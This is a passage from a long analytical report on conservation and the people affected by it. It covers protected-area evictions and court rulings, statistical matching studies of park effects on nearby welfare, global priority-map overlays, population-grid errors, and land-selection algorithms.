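The Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega, in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, waited even longer for a ruling. The government made their forest a national park in 1970, enlarged it in 1975 and evicted several thousand Batwa during the 1970s. They had lived by hunting and gathering there, and most ended up landless on the edges of other people's villages. Minority Rights Group, a campaign organisation, and a Congolese partner took their complaint to the African Commission in 2015.

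In a decision made public in 2024, the commission found that the state had evicted the Batwa without their consent or fair compensation. It also found that the state had breached their rights to property, culture, religion, natural resources and development, among others. It called on the state to return their land in the park with collective title, compensate them, apologise and change the laws that kept them out.

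By then some Batwa had tried to go back on their own. Minority Rights Group's 2022 report *To Purge the Forest by Force* described joint attacks by park guards and soldiers between 2019 and 2021 that killed at least 20 Batwa people. The park's management disputed the account. M23 rebels captured the nearby provincial capital, Bukavu, in February 2025, which made it even harder for the Congolese government to return land in the park, even if it wanted to.

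In Suriname, the Kaliña and Lokono peoples complained about three nature reserves that the government had created on their territory between 1966 and 1986. The law treated land without a registered title as state property and did not allow Indigenous peoples to own land collectively. The reserves limited what the communities could do, but the government allowed a company to mine bauxite for years inside one reserve, Wane Kreek.

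In November 2015, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname had violated the two peoples' rights to recognition as legal persons, collective property, political participation and protection by the courts. The court held that conservation and Indigenous rights were compatible in principle, provided that the people concerned could take part in decisions, use their territory and share in the benefits. It ordered Suriname to give the two peoples collective title within three years, restore the mined land and pay $1 million into a development fund. A draft law on collective land rights reached Suriname's parliament in 2021 but had not passed by early 2025.

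### How the evictions came about

In most of these cases, the problem began with land tenure laws. Laws in Kenya, Suriname and the Democratic Republic of Congo gave the state or a local council control of customary land, so officials could create a reserve without buying the land from its users or getting their agreement. A planner who builds a cost layer from registered titles today would repeat the mistake of overlooking customary claims.

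Loliondo, by contrast, shows that better land law may not be enough. Tanzanian law recognises village land and, according to the University of Arizona programme, forbids game reserves on it. The villagers also had a court order in their favour, but the government still sent in the security forces.

Officials drew the boundary in an office and told residents afterwards, if at all. Any later consultation was mostly about how people should leave, as in Ngorongoro. When residents refused to go or came back, governments and park managers usually relied on armed guards. Cutting off clinics and schools also put pressure on residents and was less likely to be filmed.

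Companies still used many of these places commercially, mining Wane Kreek, logging and planting tea in the Mau Forest, and hunting in Loliondo. This makes it harder to believe that the residents' grazing or gathering was the only use the land could not withstand. It does not prove that conservation was merely an excuse, since a government can want both wildlife and income.

### What people lost

The sociologist Michael Cernea, whose estimates for Central Africa were disputed, is better known for his list of eight ways in which displacement makes people poorer. He developed it at the World Bank in the 1990s, mainly from studies of people displaced by dams and other development projects, to help planners anticipate losses before they moved anyone. All eight appear in these cases.

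| Cernea's risk | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of land | Endorois herders lost their land around Lake Bogoria | African Commission |
| Loss of work | Ngorongoro residents complained of a ban on hiring them in local lodges | The Chanzo |
| Loss of a home | Security forces drove trucks through huts in Loliondo | Amnesty International |
| Loss of standing | The government temporarily struck Ngorongoro villages off the register | University of Arizona |
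| Hunger | Security forces destroyed food in Loliondo homes | Amnesty International |
| Illness and death | The authorities grounded a flying medical service in Ngorongoro | University of Arizona |
| Loss of shared resources | Endorois herders lost access to salt licks and pasture | African Commission |
| Broken community ties | Families from Loliondo were still living in Kenya a year later | Amnesty International |

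The list works better for people who move than for those who stay. It has no separate entry for violence or interrupted schooling, although both were prominent in Tanzania. It also barely covers sacred places, which the Endorois and the Ogiek both treated as central to their claims and which land elsewhere cannot replace.

These losses also led to further losses. In Loliondo, people facing criminal charges sold livestock to pay their lawyers, while others lost cattle to fines for grazing on land their families had used for decades. A household that kept its house could still gradually lose most of the livestock it lived on.

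## Statistical comparisons of people and forests inside and outside protected areas

Eviction counts and court cases don't show whether protected areas generally make the people near them richer or poorer. Economists and ecologists have studied this with censuses, household surveys and satellite images. Most of their studies find that protected areas have, on average, left the people now living nearby no poorer, and sometimes better off. Much of the apparent conflict between these findings and the cases of Loliondo and Lake Bogoria comes from which people the surveys include and which questions are on them.

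### How matching works

A simple comparison of places inside and outside parks is misleading because governments have tended to put parks on remote, unproductive land, where people would probably be poor with or without a park. If villages beside a park earn less than the national average, the park may not be the cause.

Researchers usually deal with this by matching, which works as follows:

1. They decide which households count as exposed to a park, such as all those within 10 kilometres of one.
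2. They list characteristics that affect both where parks go and how well people live, such as altitude, rainfall, soil and distance from a city.
3. They pair each exposed household with one or more similar households far from any park, and often drop those with no good counterpart.
4. They check that the two groups now look alike on average. A common rule is that they should differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much households vary) on each characteristic.
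5. They subtract.

Estimated effect = average of (outcome for an exposed household − outcome for its match)

A herder in dry hills two days' walk from a town is compared with another herder in dry hills, rather than with a shopkeeper in the capital. The same method works for villages or squares of forest.

The difference measures the park's effect only under strong assumptions. The list in step 2 must include everything important that influences both the park's location and the outcome. The park must not affect the comparison households, for example by pushing evicted families onto their land. The characteristics used for pairing should not themselves be affected by the park. For example, if a park stopped the government from building a road, pairing households by distance from a road hides part of the harm. Finally, the people near the park today must be the ones who would have been there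 without it, or at least similar to them.

Researchers could easily leave political influence off the list of characteristics. Dawson, Haass and colleagues (2024) studied protected areas that African governments had created since independence. They found fewer on the land of ethnic groups with a share of political power, but more of the protected areas likely to earn money from tourists. Groups with allies in government may also get better roads and schools, so researchers who ignore politics could attribute wealth to a safari park when it came from those allies. Researchers cannot rule out such hidden factors, but they can calculate how strong one would have to be to cancel their result.

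### What the main studies found

The best-known early study, by Kwaw Andam, Paul Ferraro and colleagues in 2010, shows how much matching can matter. In national data from Costa Rica and Thailand, communities near protected areas were much poorer than the national average. But when the researchers compared them with similar communities elsewhere, protection appeared to have reduced poverty in both countries.

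Ferraro and Merlin Hanauer later studied why protected areas had reduced poverty in Costa Rica. Tourism accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reduction, while changes in forest cover made no difference on average, according to Mongabay's *Economists find that protected areas reduce poverty in Costa Rica* (2014).

The largest household study, *Evaluating the impacts of protected areas on human well-being* (Naidoo, Gerkey and colleagues, 2019), covers 34 developing countries. It uses health surveys that record what households own and how tall their young children are. The researchers matched about 20,000 households within 10 kilometres of a protected area with about 40,000 farther away, and matched children in the same way, 87,000 in total. They then estimated how living near each kind of protected area would change these outcomes for a rural household.

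| Protected area nearby | Household wealth | Likelihood of poverty | Children's height-for-age score | Likelihood of stunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (IUCN I–IV), with tourists | +16.7% | −16.1% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Multiple-use (V–VI), with tourists | +20.1% | −25.7% | +9.8% | −13.4% |
| Multiple-use, no recorded tourists | No clear effect | −8.8% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
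| Strict, no recorded tourists | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The researchers found no harm in any of these groups. However, only about 15% of the protected areas had recorded tourists, so the gains in wealth came from a small minority of them. The health results were no longer statistically clear when the researchers used a distance of 5 or 20 kilometres instead of 10. Most of the data came from a single point in time, and the researchers rated their results as moderately sensitive to hidden factors.

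A third influential work, *A global assessment of the social and conservation outcomes of protected areas* by Oldekop, Holmes and colleagues, reviews 171 published studies, most of them qualitative, on outcomes for local people and nature in 165 protected areas. The studies were more likely to report good overall results for people in protected areas that allowed sustainable use than in strict ones. They were also more likely to report good results for conservation in areas where they reported good results for people.

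This review found that many protected areas harmed people's livelihoods, although supporters often cite it as evidence that such areas can benefit everyone. Of the 156 protected areas in one of its analyses, 60 had only harmful effects on people's non-cash livelihoods, such as subsistence farming and hunting, 12 had only beneficial effects, and 40 had both. The review also favours co-management, in which communities and conservation bodies run an area together, but the evidence for this comes from only eight co-managed areas.

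The review also excluded the six protected areas with negative overall results for people, because all six came from one study by Kai Schmidt-Soltau, whose Central African figures are disputed. The exclusion is defensible, but it means that the final sample could not contain an overall negative result.

### Newer studies

Later studies have mostly found that protected areas have a small or positive average effect on income. Mammides compared matched regions from a set of 5,800 in eleven countries and found no link between protected areas and higher poverty rates. *Do protected areas increase household income*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found a small positive effect, although studies from Africa were less likely to show one than studies from Asia or South America.

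By far the largest estimated benefit comes from South Africa. Engist, Englander and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for The Long-Run Impacts Of Protected Areas*, used machine learning to estimate what household incomes would be today without protected areas created up to a century ago. Newer areas made little difference, but older ones appeared to bring large gains. They estimated that protected areas raise total household income by about 300 billion rand a year, roughly 10% of GDP in 2011, which they equate to 7.6 million jobs.

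That is hard to believe, because the country had only about 14 million employed people at the time. Part of the explanation may be that businesses and workers moved towards the parks from elsewhere, which would raise incomes near the parks without making the country richer.

*Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* (Jago, Gizaw and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result. It compared 401 households near protected areas with 401 matched households at least 20 kilometres away, using a national survey that visited the same households in 2011–12 and 2015–16. Between the two visits, households near protected areas lost about a month of adequate food a year, while the matched households had almost no change. After adjustment, the difference was 1.23 months, or about 3.9 million household-months when multiplied by the 3.2 million households living within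 10 kilometres of a protected area. Households near protected areas also fell behind in what they owned, but their diets were no less varied.

The food result held in all 56 alternative versions of the matching the researchers tried. The result for possessions was weaker, with the same direction in 70% of them. One concern is a severe drought around the time of the second survey, which may have harmed areas near parks more than others. But a hidden factor would have to be more than nine times as influential as the land's suitability for farming to cancel the results.

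*The impact of protected areas on the rural households' incomes in Ethiopia* (Estifanos, Polyakov and colleagues, 2020) also used matching, but covered only three national parks. *Assessment of losses to the local population due to restrictions*, a later paper on a Russian park, reports that households in and beside the three Ethiopian parks had higher incomes than households outside. The two Ethiopian results do not necessarily conflict, because the three parks may differ from other protected areas, and a household's income is a different measure from the change in its food supply over four years. Jago and colleagues also found large differences between protected areas. Of the 25 they could assess individually, 12 had better environmental outcomes than their matches but worse outcomes for people, five had the reverse, five did better on both and three did worse on both.

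### The missing evictees

Nearly all these studies measure the people who live near a park now. If a government removed some of the original residents, the results leave out their losses, and the average for everyone else can rise even though the original community has become poorer.

Suppose 100 households each earn $1,000 a year. The government creates a park and removes 20 of the households, whose incomes fall to $400 each. Of the 80 that stay, 10 get well-paid work at a tourist lodge and the other 70 lose some of their grazing land.

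| Group | Households | Income before | Income after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodge workers | 10 | $1,000 | $2,700 | $27,000 |
| Others who stay | 70 | $1,000 | $900 | $63,000 |
| Removed | 20 | $1,000 | $400 | $8,000 |
| **Everyone** | **100** | **$1,000** | **$980** | **$98,000** |

A survey team arrives ten years later and interviews the 80 households near the park. Their average income is $90,000 ÷ 80 = $1,125. In a similar village far from any park, the average is still $1,000, so the team reports a gain of 12.5%. But the average income of the original community's 100 households has fallen by 2%, and 90 of them are worse off.

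Even with flawless matching, a comparison of village incomes can favor a park if it leaves out the households that were removed. The average near the park can rise without anyone there earning more. In a village of 100 households, if the 20 removed had earned $500 each and the other 80 had earned $1,125, removing the poorest fifth would have raised the average from $1,000 to $1,125. The comparison would look even better for the park if the removed households had settled in the comparison village and lowered its average.

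How much this matters depends on what share of the people near a park the government removed:

Change for the original community = (share who stayed × their gain) − (share removed × their loss)

In the example, this is 0.8 × 12.5% − 0.2 × 60% = −2%. Naidoo and colleagues estimated a larger increase in wealth, 16.7%, near strict parks with tourists. If the people who stayed gained that much and the removed households again lost 60%, the community would lose overall once the government removed more than about 22% of its households. Few governments can have removed that large a share of the people within 10 kilometres of a park, since most of them already lived outside the boundary. Counting the missing evictees is therefore unlikely to reverse the average result for 34 countries, but it could easily reverse the result for a single park or for the villages that stood inside it.

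Naidoo and colleagues list past displacement among the things they could not measure. The Ethiopian study followed the same households over time, which helped account for later moves, but all the protected areas it analysed existed by 2000, so anyone evicted when those areas were created had left long before the first interview. The South African study is especially vulnerable to this problem because its largest gains come from the oldest parks, while its income data come from the 2001 and 2011 censuses. Current Conservation's *Land Restitution and Protected Areas in South Africa* describes how governments removed people from all or part of some protected areas. The censuses would record a family removed in the 1950s, if at all, as residents of the place where they later settled.

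### Other reasons the averages look better than the cases

Averages can also hide losses among the people who stayed. PROFOR, a World Bank forest programme, found that only 14% of households around Zambia's Lower Zambezi National Park earned wages from tourism, and only 6.4% around South Luangwa. Other households may benefit when lodge workers spend their wages locally, but these are not necessarily the households that lost land.

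*Distributional effects of marine conservation on coastal livelihoods in Eastern Indonesia* (2026) followed more than 10,000 households around ten marine protected areas between 2010 and 2017. Poverty fell overall, but inequalities by gender, age, occupation and tenure persisted. For *Rethinking entrenched narratives about protected areas and human wellbeing*, Woodhouse, Bedelian and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 papers and interviewed 25 experts. They concluded that conservation can reduce material poverty, but that the harm from exclusion often falls on the poorest people.

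Naidoo and colleagues found that households near parks with tourists were less likely to be poor, so richer households cannot have taken all the gains, even if some households' losses are hidden.

The evidence is stronger that the gains depend on the type of protected area. The Costa Rican study traces most of them to tourism, and the 34-country study finds them only where there are tourists or where people may use the land, so neither study supports expecting the same gains from a strict reserve without tourists. Naidoo and colleagues also warned that their results might not hold if protected areas expanded into different kinds of places. Ethiopia would have to expand into such places to reach 30%, because it would need to more than triple its protected land and the gaps in its network are in more accessible and more heavily farmed areas.

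Finally, surveys miss losses that have no price. Data on household goods and children's height cannot show that a family has lost its ancestors' graves or a place of worship, and a rise in average income would not have answered the Endorois and Ogiek claims to their sacred places. Oldekop and colleagues looked for cultural effects, but for 114 of 156 protected areas the published studies did not report any, good or bad. The team sensibly treated these as gaps in the evidence.

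### Forests under Indigenous and local control

Supporters of strict protection can accept all this and still argue that wildlife will disappear unless people leave. Researchers have tested part of that argument by comparing forests on Indigenous land with forests in state protected areas.

In 2021, Jocelyne Sze and colleagues compared forest loss on Indigenous land, in protected areas and on unprotected land across the tropics. They used satellite data from 2010 to 2018 and matched places on Indigenous land and in protected areas with similar unprotected places. Indigenous lands lost about a fifth less forest than the matched unprotected land. They avoided forest loss about as well as protected areas in Asia and the Americas, and better in Africa.

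A 2026 study of the Ecuadorian Amazon compared government-protected forests, community forests under formal conservation agreements, and Indigenous territories with no such agreement. According to Mongabay's *Indigenous territories maintain Amazon forest just as well as protected areas* (2026), the researchers examined long-term changes in greenness, sudden disturbances, and the forest's response to the 2015–16 drought. The community forests did best on some measures, especially recovery from drought. The Indigenous territories were in similar condition overall and had the largest share of land growing greener. Mongabay's account does not mention statistical matching, so differences in location may explain some of these results.

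Broader reviews support similar conclusions. In 2021, Neil Dawson and colleagues reviewed 169 publications and found good results for both people and nature in 56% of cases under local control, compared with 16% of cases under outside control. In 2024, they sorted a larger set of studies by how much say residents had, from none to full autonomy. Results were generally better where residents had more control.

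These percentages show an association but do not prove that local control caused the better results. Communities may find it easier to keep control where loggers and farmers have little interest in the land, and researchers may prefer to write about successes. *Reviewing the science on 50 years of conservation* also reports mounting evidence for local control, but says that gaps in global monitoring make it very difficult to compare forms of governance. In 2018, about 80% of the sites in the world database were in Europe and North America.

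Doing as well as a protected area is also not a very high standard. A review by the Toulouse economist Reynaert and co-authors found that protection has usually had at most a modest effect on forest cover, with stronger effects where development pressure is high.

Some findings favour stricter protection:

- In the Brazilian Amazon, Christoph Nolte and colleagues found in 2013 that strict protected areas prevented more deforestation than those allowing sustainable use. Indigenous lands did particularly well where the pressure to clear forest was high.
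- A second study by Sze and colleagues, in 2022, measured how intact forests were instead of how much had disappeared. The best results came from places that were both Indigenous land and protected areas, while Indigenous land alone did less well in Asia and the Americas.
- In Ethiopia, Jago and colleagues found that strict protected areas reduced forest loss by 25%, while less strict ones had no clear effect on it. The less strict ones reduced the spread of farmland by more, however, at 73% against 44%.
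- Denny, Englander and Hunnicutt, in *Private management of African protected areas improves wildlife and tourism outcomes*, found less elephant poaching and more birds after African Parks took over from governments. The effect on rural wealth was unclear, and the risk of armed groups targeting civilians rose.

The elephants illustrate a limit of the satellite studies, which measure tree cover rather than wildlife. A forest can keep its canopy while hunters kill most of its large animals, so good results on Indigenous land do not show that wildlife is doing equally well there.

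Even so, the forest evidence is strong enough to reject the general claim that conservation requires exclusion. Many tropical forests that people live in and use have lost no more trees than comparable state parks. The findings in favour of strict protection support the narrower claim that limits on clearing or hunting can help in some places. Residents can agree to such limits and help enforce them without leaving. None of these studies compares parks where residents were evicted with similar parks where they were allowed to stay, and a government would need that comparison to justify an eviction on ecological grounds.

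## Overlays of global priority maps on inhabited land

Researchers can measure what a protected area did to its neighbours only after a government has created it. To estimate whom the next ones might affect, they use an overlay. They take a map of places that somebody has proposed for protection, lay it over a map of where people live, and count the people inside. The arithmetic is simple once they have divided the land into cells, often about five kilometres across:

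People exposed = sum over all cells of (1 if the proposal includes the cell, 0 if not) × (people living in the cell)

Overlaying a priority map on inhabited land measures how many residents are exposed to possible conservation measures, but it does not predict how many will be evicted. *Social implications of the 30×30 global conservation target* (Fajardo, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 396 million people already live inside protected areas and OECMs, so living inside a boundary does not necessarily mean removal. Counts of residents omit people who live outside the boundary but graze animals or gather food within it.

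### How many people live on priority land

Schleicher, Zaehringer and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting half the planet could directly affect over one billion people*, examined "Half Earth", a proposal to protect half of the planet. Its supporters had not agreed on which half, so the researchers made their own rule for selecting land. They added land to the existing protected areas in each of the world's 846 ecoregions, which are areas with distinct ecosystems and species, until half of each ecoregion was covered. They started with the grid cells that had the lowest human footprint, an index of pressures such as roads, farmland and buildings.

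More than 1 billion people lived in the resulting areas, 760 million of them outside existing protected areas. The researchers then left out ecoregions where a fifth or less of the natural habitat survives, because the proposal's own supporters considered protecting half the land unrealistic there. That reduced the number of people on newly protected land to 170 million. The main uncertainty is therefore the rule, since one decision about which ecoregions to include lowered the count by more than three-quarters.

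In *The minimum land area requiring conservation attention to safeguard biodiversity*, Allan, Possingham and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest area that would meet a set of ecological goals. They began with existing protected areas, other sites of recognised importance for biodiversity, and ecologically intact land, then added the least extra land needed to cover a set share of each species' range and each ecoregion. The total came to 64 million square kilometres, or 44% of the world's land, and more than 1.8 billion people lived there.

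"Conservation attention" could mean anything from a protected area to a land-use policy, so this is not an estimate of how many people would live in parks. The locations are also uncertain. When the team reran the analysis with other measures of land cost, the selected areas overlapped by only 58% on average. Co-author Thomas Worsdell said that earlier studies of this kind had rarely considered the people living on the land. In Rights and Resources Initiative's *New research says 44% of Earth’s land area* (2022), he said the omission had "rendered rural populations invisible" to policymakers.

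The overlay by Fajardo and colleagues is the most useful for 30 by 30 because they compared three ways of reaching the target. Each adds 12.8% of the world's land to what governments already report as conserved.

| Rule for choosing the new land | Residents of all conserved land, old and new | Residents of new land in places with low human development | Share of tropical residents on new land whose households harvest wild products |
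|---|---|---|---|
| Represent as many vertebrate species and ecosystems as possible | 2.2 billion | 195 million | 34% |
| Protect places that provide people with services such as clean water, pollination and carbon storage | 1 billion | 118 million | 67% |
| Recognise Indigenous and traditional territories with little human modification | 517 million | 73 million | 91% |

Human development here is an index that combines income, education and health. Only 4.7% of the new land appears under all three rules. The number of new residents ranges from about 120 million to 1.8 billion depending on which priority is chosen, a fifteenfold difference that would exist even if the data had no errors.

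The territories rule exposes the fewest people, but 61% of them live in places with low human development, compared with 11% under the species rule. A planner who tried only to minimise the number of people exposed could therefore concentrate restrictions on those least able to absorb a loss. However, communities already govern the land under the territories rule, so recognising that land need not restrict them. Fajardo and colleagues did not call any of the three rules socially best, but they concluded that governments could meet the social parts of Target 3 only if most new areas avoided strict, top-down protection, although some species might need strict protection in some places.

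### Land without a title

An overlay can also show whose land a proposal includes, if a tenure map exists. Garnett, Burgess and colleagues (2018) published the best-known global map of Indigenous land in *A spatial overview of the global importance of Indigenous lands for conservation*. They combined 127 sources, including state land registers, participatory maps, census-based models and published scholarly maps, and counted a place as Indigenous land if at least one source marked it that way. They did not propose areas for protection or count residents.

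The mapped Indigenous land covered 37.9 million square kilometres in 87 countries, or 28% of the world's land. It made up at least 40% of the area protected at the time, although the data could not show whether its owners had agreed to the protection or how they used the land.

Garnett and colleagues warned that a blank area on their map means only that they found no public spatial data showing an Indigenous connection to the land. Indigenous people may still live there or have a claim. Blanks are likely where a government refuses to recognise Indigenous peoples or has never registered customary land. The map also leaves out farmers, herders and fishers who do not identify as Indigenous. Fajardo and colleagues cite a broader estimate, which includes local communities' land, of at least 32% of the world's land, and they expect the real share to be higher. A ministry that lays a proposed park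 over such a map and finds no overlap has therefore learned very little about whether anybody would lose land.

### People missing from population grids

To make a population grid, a modeller divides each district's census count among the district's cells, either evenly or by assigning more people to cells where satellites and other sources show buildings, roads or lights at night. Suppose a census records 10,000 people in a dry district but misses 2,000 herders who are away with their animals. The modeller assigns the 10,000 to the towns and villages and none to the pasture. An overlay of a reserve on that pasture will then show no people inside the reserve, although 2,000 people depend on the land.

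Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) tested five population grids in rural areas using resettlement records from 307 dams in 35 countries. When a reservoir floods a valley, dam authorities report how many people they resettled. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* compares those reports with the five grids' population estimates for the flooded areas.

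| Population grid | Difference from reported resettlement |
|---|---|
| WorldPop | −53% |
| GWP | −65% |
| GRUMP | −67% |
| LandScan | −68% |
| GHS-POP | −84% |

Schleicher and colleagues used LandScan population data, and the 44% estimate is based on the same source. Fajardo and colleagues used GHS-POP for their main results. GHS-POP places people where satellites detect buildings, and earlier research had found that its building map picked up only about 4% of rural buildings.

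Scaling up the overlays by these percentages would be wrong. China had 203 of the 307 dams, the data stop in 2010, and some grids had improved by then. WorldPop's shortfall, for example, fell from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010. Resettlement figures may also include some people who lived just above the waterline. And the overlays include townspeople, for whom the errors are probably smaller. But the dam results suggest that the overlays undercount people in remote places, where planners are most likely to look for land. Fajardo and colleagues got similar overall results with three other population datasets, but they acknowledged that all the grids may share the same errors.

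The dam test reveals little about mobile herders, because it compares the grids with counts of people whom officials found and resettled. The evidence on herders is less precise. *Making Pastoralists Count*, a paper on health surveys of nomadic people, reports that household surveys usually assume a family has a fixed home and often draw their samples from censuses that missed people on the move. Estimates of the world's mobile herders range from 50 million to 217.5 million. *Global and country-level estimates of human population at high altitude*, which used LandScan, also warns that censuses underrepresent nomads and herders.

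Better censuses would fix only part of this problem. A population grid records each person at one location, but a herding family may need a dry-season pasture, a wet-season pasture and the route between them. If a new reserve closes the route, the family could lose its herd even though the grid correctly places its home many kilometres from the reserve.

### Used land that looks empty or degraded

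The human footprint index combines data on buildings, cropland, pasture, population density, night-time lights, roads, railways and navigable waterways. Scores run from 0 to 50, and researchers often treat land that scores below 4 as natural. By that measure, 67% of Indigenous land is natural, compared with 44% of other land.

People can easily mistake a low index score for a sign that land is unused. Garnett and colleagues pointed out that no global data exist on grazing, burning, hunting or fishing, though they considered the index a suitable substitute. It may well be suitable for comparing the condition of large areas, which was their purpose, but it is a poor guide to livelihoods because a forest where 500 people hunt and gather can score the same as one that nobody enters.

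For their half-Earth overlay, Schleicher and colleagues selected the cells with the lowest human footprint first, to avoid farms and dense settlement and produce a cautious estimate. They acknowledged that the footprint index misses some less intensive human influences. Their rule would therefore tend to exclude a commercial farm but select a hunting ground or an unfenced pasture. It probably keeps the number of residents down, but a high proportion of those residents may live directly off the land.

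The opposite error is to treat used land as damaged. The index measures pressure on land, not its ecological condition, so small fields, fallow plots and grazing can raise the score of a place where farming and wildlife have coexisted for centuries. Restoration maps carry a related risk. *Data justice and biodiversity conservation* (Pritchard, Sauls and colleagues, 2022) cites ecologists who found that a 2014 atlas of forest restoration opportunities had misrepresented tropical grasslands. Someone who relied on that atlas could plant trees on healthy pasture.

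All of these errors often affect the same land. A dry-season pasture may have no registered owner, no buildings and a very low human footprint, so it looks empty on three maps.

### Data justice and the territories map

Pritchard and colleagues developed a data justice framework for spotting this kind of unfairness. Data justice, a term they take from earlier research, means fairness in how data make people visible, represent them and affect how they are treated. The framework has five elements, each with questions for researchers to ask about their data. The table applies these elements to the map of Indigenous and traditional territories that Fajardo and colleagues made for their third rule.

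| Element | What to ask | Answer for the territories map |
|---|---|---|
| Data composition | Whom do the data show, and whom do they hide? | The researchers combined 270 areas from a registry of community conservation with a global dataset of Indigenous and community lands, which they described as incomplete |
| Data control | Who decides what the data contain and who may see them? | The researchers chose the sources and the rules, and published only a coarse map, to protect sensitive boundaries |
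| Data access | Who can get the data and benefit from them? | The source data are public, but using them takes software and training that few villages have |
| Data processing and use | What did the analysts assume or leave out? | They dropped land above a threshold of human modification, then removed cells at random until coverage fell from 36% to 30% |
| Data consequences | Who can act on the results, and who gains or pays? | A government could use the map to support recognition of customary land, or to count that land towards 30% without asking anyone |

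The coarse map has cells one degree wide, or about 110 kilometres at the equator. A mining company therefore cannot use it to find a community's boundary, but the community cannot use it as evidence in a land claim either. The framework can identify this difficulty but not resolve it.

Farmland covers only 8% of the new land under the territories rule, compared with 61% under the species rule. This is partly because the researchers had already used the threshold to exclude the more heavily modified Indigenous land, so the low figure does not show that Indigenous peoples rarely farm.

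Outsiders can work all this out from the paper, which is to the researchers' credit. Two of them, Rose Pritchard and Dan Brockington, had also helped write the data justice framework.

### The argument over global maps

Vynne, Cajune and colleagues, who had proposed the plans, replied to the estimate of 1 billion people in *Preserving nature does not require human displacement*. They objected that they had never called for protecting half of every ecoregion, and certainly not where farms feed large populations. They added that their method excludes cities, so it could not select the parts of London that the other team's rule had included.

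These objections are good against the one billion figure but weaker against the 170 million, which Schleicher and colleagues had calculated for the ecoregions where the proposal's supporters thought half was achievable. The reply also disputed that a billion people would be displaced, but Schleicher and colleagues had written only that the plan would directly affect that many.

Vynne and colleagues also went too far in arguing that protecting India's remaining natural land, about 12% of the country, would avoid displacement because their maps leave out settled areas. This would follow only if nobody used the natural land, but much Indigenous land around the world counts as natural, and many of India's national parks have had residents.

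They argued more convincingly that a global target leaves local people free to choose which places to protect and how, and that losing nature also harms people. An overlay counts the people a new protected area might restrict but leaves out those who would suffer if the forest upstream disappeared.

Other critics object to global priority maps in general. Wyborn and Evans argued in a 2021 article that conservation needed to break free from them. As Pritchard and colleagues summarise the argument, the growing number of global analyses crowds out other ways of understanding conservation, such as local knowledge that cannot be turned into a worldwide dataset. This is plausible, but it depends on how researchers and funders divide their attention, which Pritchard and colleagues do not measure.

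Restoration maps have met a similar objection. After Strassburg and co-authors published a global map of restoration priorities in 2020, Forrest Fleischman and others argued in *Nature* that marginalised people must inform such priorities. Fajardo and colleagues, who include Fleischman, cite that article on the danger of ignoring local needs in places with some of the lowest incomes and the worst education and health. Pritchard and colleagues note that the main place to challenge a global map is the letters pages of academic journals, which many of the people affected cannot use.

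The best argument for global maps is that some decisions are made globally. Neugarten and co-authors, who made the map of nature's services behind the second 30-by-30 rule, argue in *Mapping the planet's critical areas for biodiversity and nature's contributions to people* (2024) that comparable data across countries help governments set international targets and direct investment. Such maps can also support Indigenous rights. *Indigenous Peoples' lands are threatened by industrial development* (Kennedy, Fariss and colleagues, 2023) combines the 2018 map of Indigenous land with maps of pressure from mining, energy, farming and urban growth. It finds that nearly 60% of Indigenous land faces a moderate or high threat, and argues for stronger territorial rights in response. Advocates would lose this evidence if researchers gave up global mapping.

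Some researchers who use these maps, including Jocelyne Sze, who led the tropical comparisons of forest loss on Indigenous land, have called for more care in making and reading them. In *Prospects and perils in the geospatial turn of conservation*, Sze and Sauls (2025) describe a shift towards choosing conservation priorities from large spatial datasets. They accept that the shift has produced useful tools, but warn that it may undermine efforts to base conservation on rights and on more than one set of values. Researchers in richer countries still make most global maps, even where the data are open. Sze and Sauls urge conservationists to consider the political, economic and cultural context of the data instead of simply asking for more data.

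A global map can help donors estimate which regions will need the most money, and whether a target is compatible with the number of people living on the land. National and local planners then need their own data on tenure, seasonal use and what residents want, including maps that residents make themselves. Jago and colleagues similarly argue for working out what each country can achieve and at what cost. Global data cannot substitute for this national and local work. Fajardo and colleagues reported results by continent because their data were not good enough to analyse single countries, let alone the boundary of a single park.

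## Computer experiments with planning algorithms

Once planners have maps of species, costs and people, a program uses them to select places to protect. Researchers can test this step by running the program several times, changing one input or rule each time, and comparing which places it selects and who would lose from each plan. Real evictions can't be rerun this way, but the losses in these experiments are only estimates because the plans exist only on a computer.

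### The selection problem

The usual task, in Naidoo (2006), is to meet a conservation target, such as 10% of every species' range, at the least cost. In symbols:

minimise Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

subject to Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ tⱼ for every species j, where each xᵢ is 0 or 1

Here cᵢ is the cost of planning unit i, and xᵢ is 1 if the plan includes that unit and 0 otherwise. Similarly, rᵢⱼ is the amount of species j in unit i, and tⱼ is the target for that species. The program looks for the cheapest set of units that meets the target for every species.

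None of these symbols represents a community, so a community's losses affect the result only if a planner adds them to the costs or locks out some units by fixing their xᵢ at 0.

Suppose a region has three planning units, and a plan must include species A and B at least once each. Unit 1 has both species and a market cost of 2. Unit 2 has only A and costs 7, and Unit 3 has only B and costs 6. The plan can meet the requirement with Unit 1 alone, at a cost of 2, or with Units 2 and 3 together, at a cost of 13. The optimiser selects Unit 1, a forest that a community depends on for its livelihood and that has a low market cost because nobody holds a title to it.

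| How the planner treats the community's use | Cost of Unit 1 | Cost of Units 2 and 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 2 | 13 | Unit 1 |
| Values it at 10 | 12 | 13 | Unit 1 |
| Values it at 14 | 16 | 13 | Units 2 and 3 |
| Locks Unit 1 out | Not available | 13 | Units 2 and 3 |

The plan changes when the community's use is valued at more than 11. A planner who values it at 10 has counted the loss but still takes the forest, and counting the loss does not compensate the community. Even a value of 14 protects the community only while the alternatives stay cheap. If the price of Unit 2 rose from 7 to 11, Units 2 and 3 would cost 17 together and the optimiser would select Unit 1 again, although nothing about the community had changed.

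A planning program can select a high-cost unit if the benefits are large enough, but it cannot break a constraint. Marxan, the most widely used of these programs, treats even a missed species target as a penalty to weigh against other costs, but it never selects a locked-out unit.

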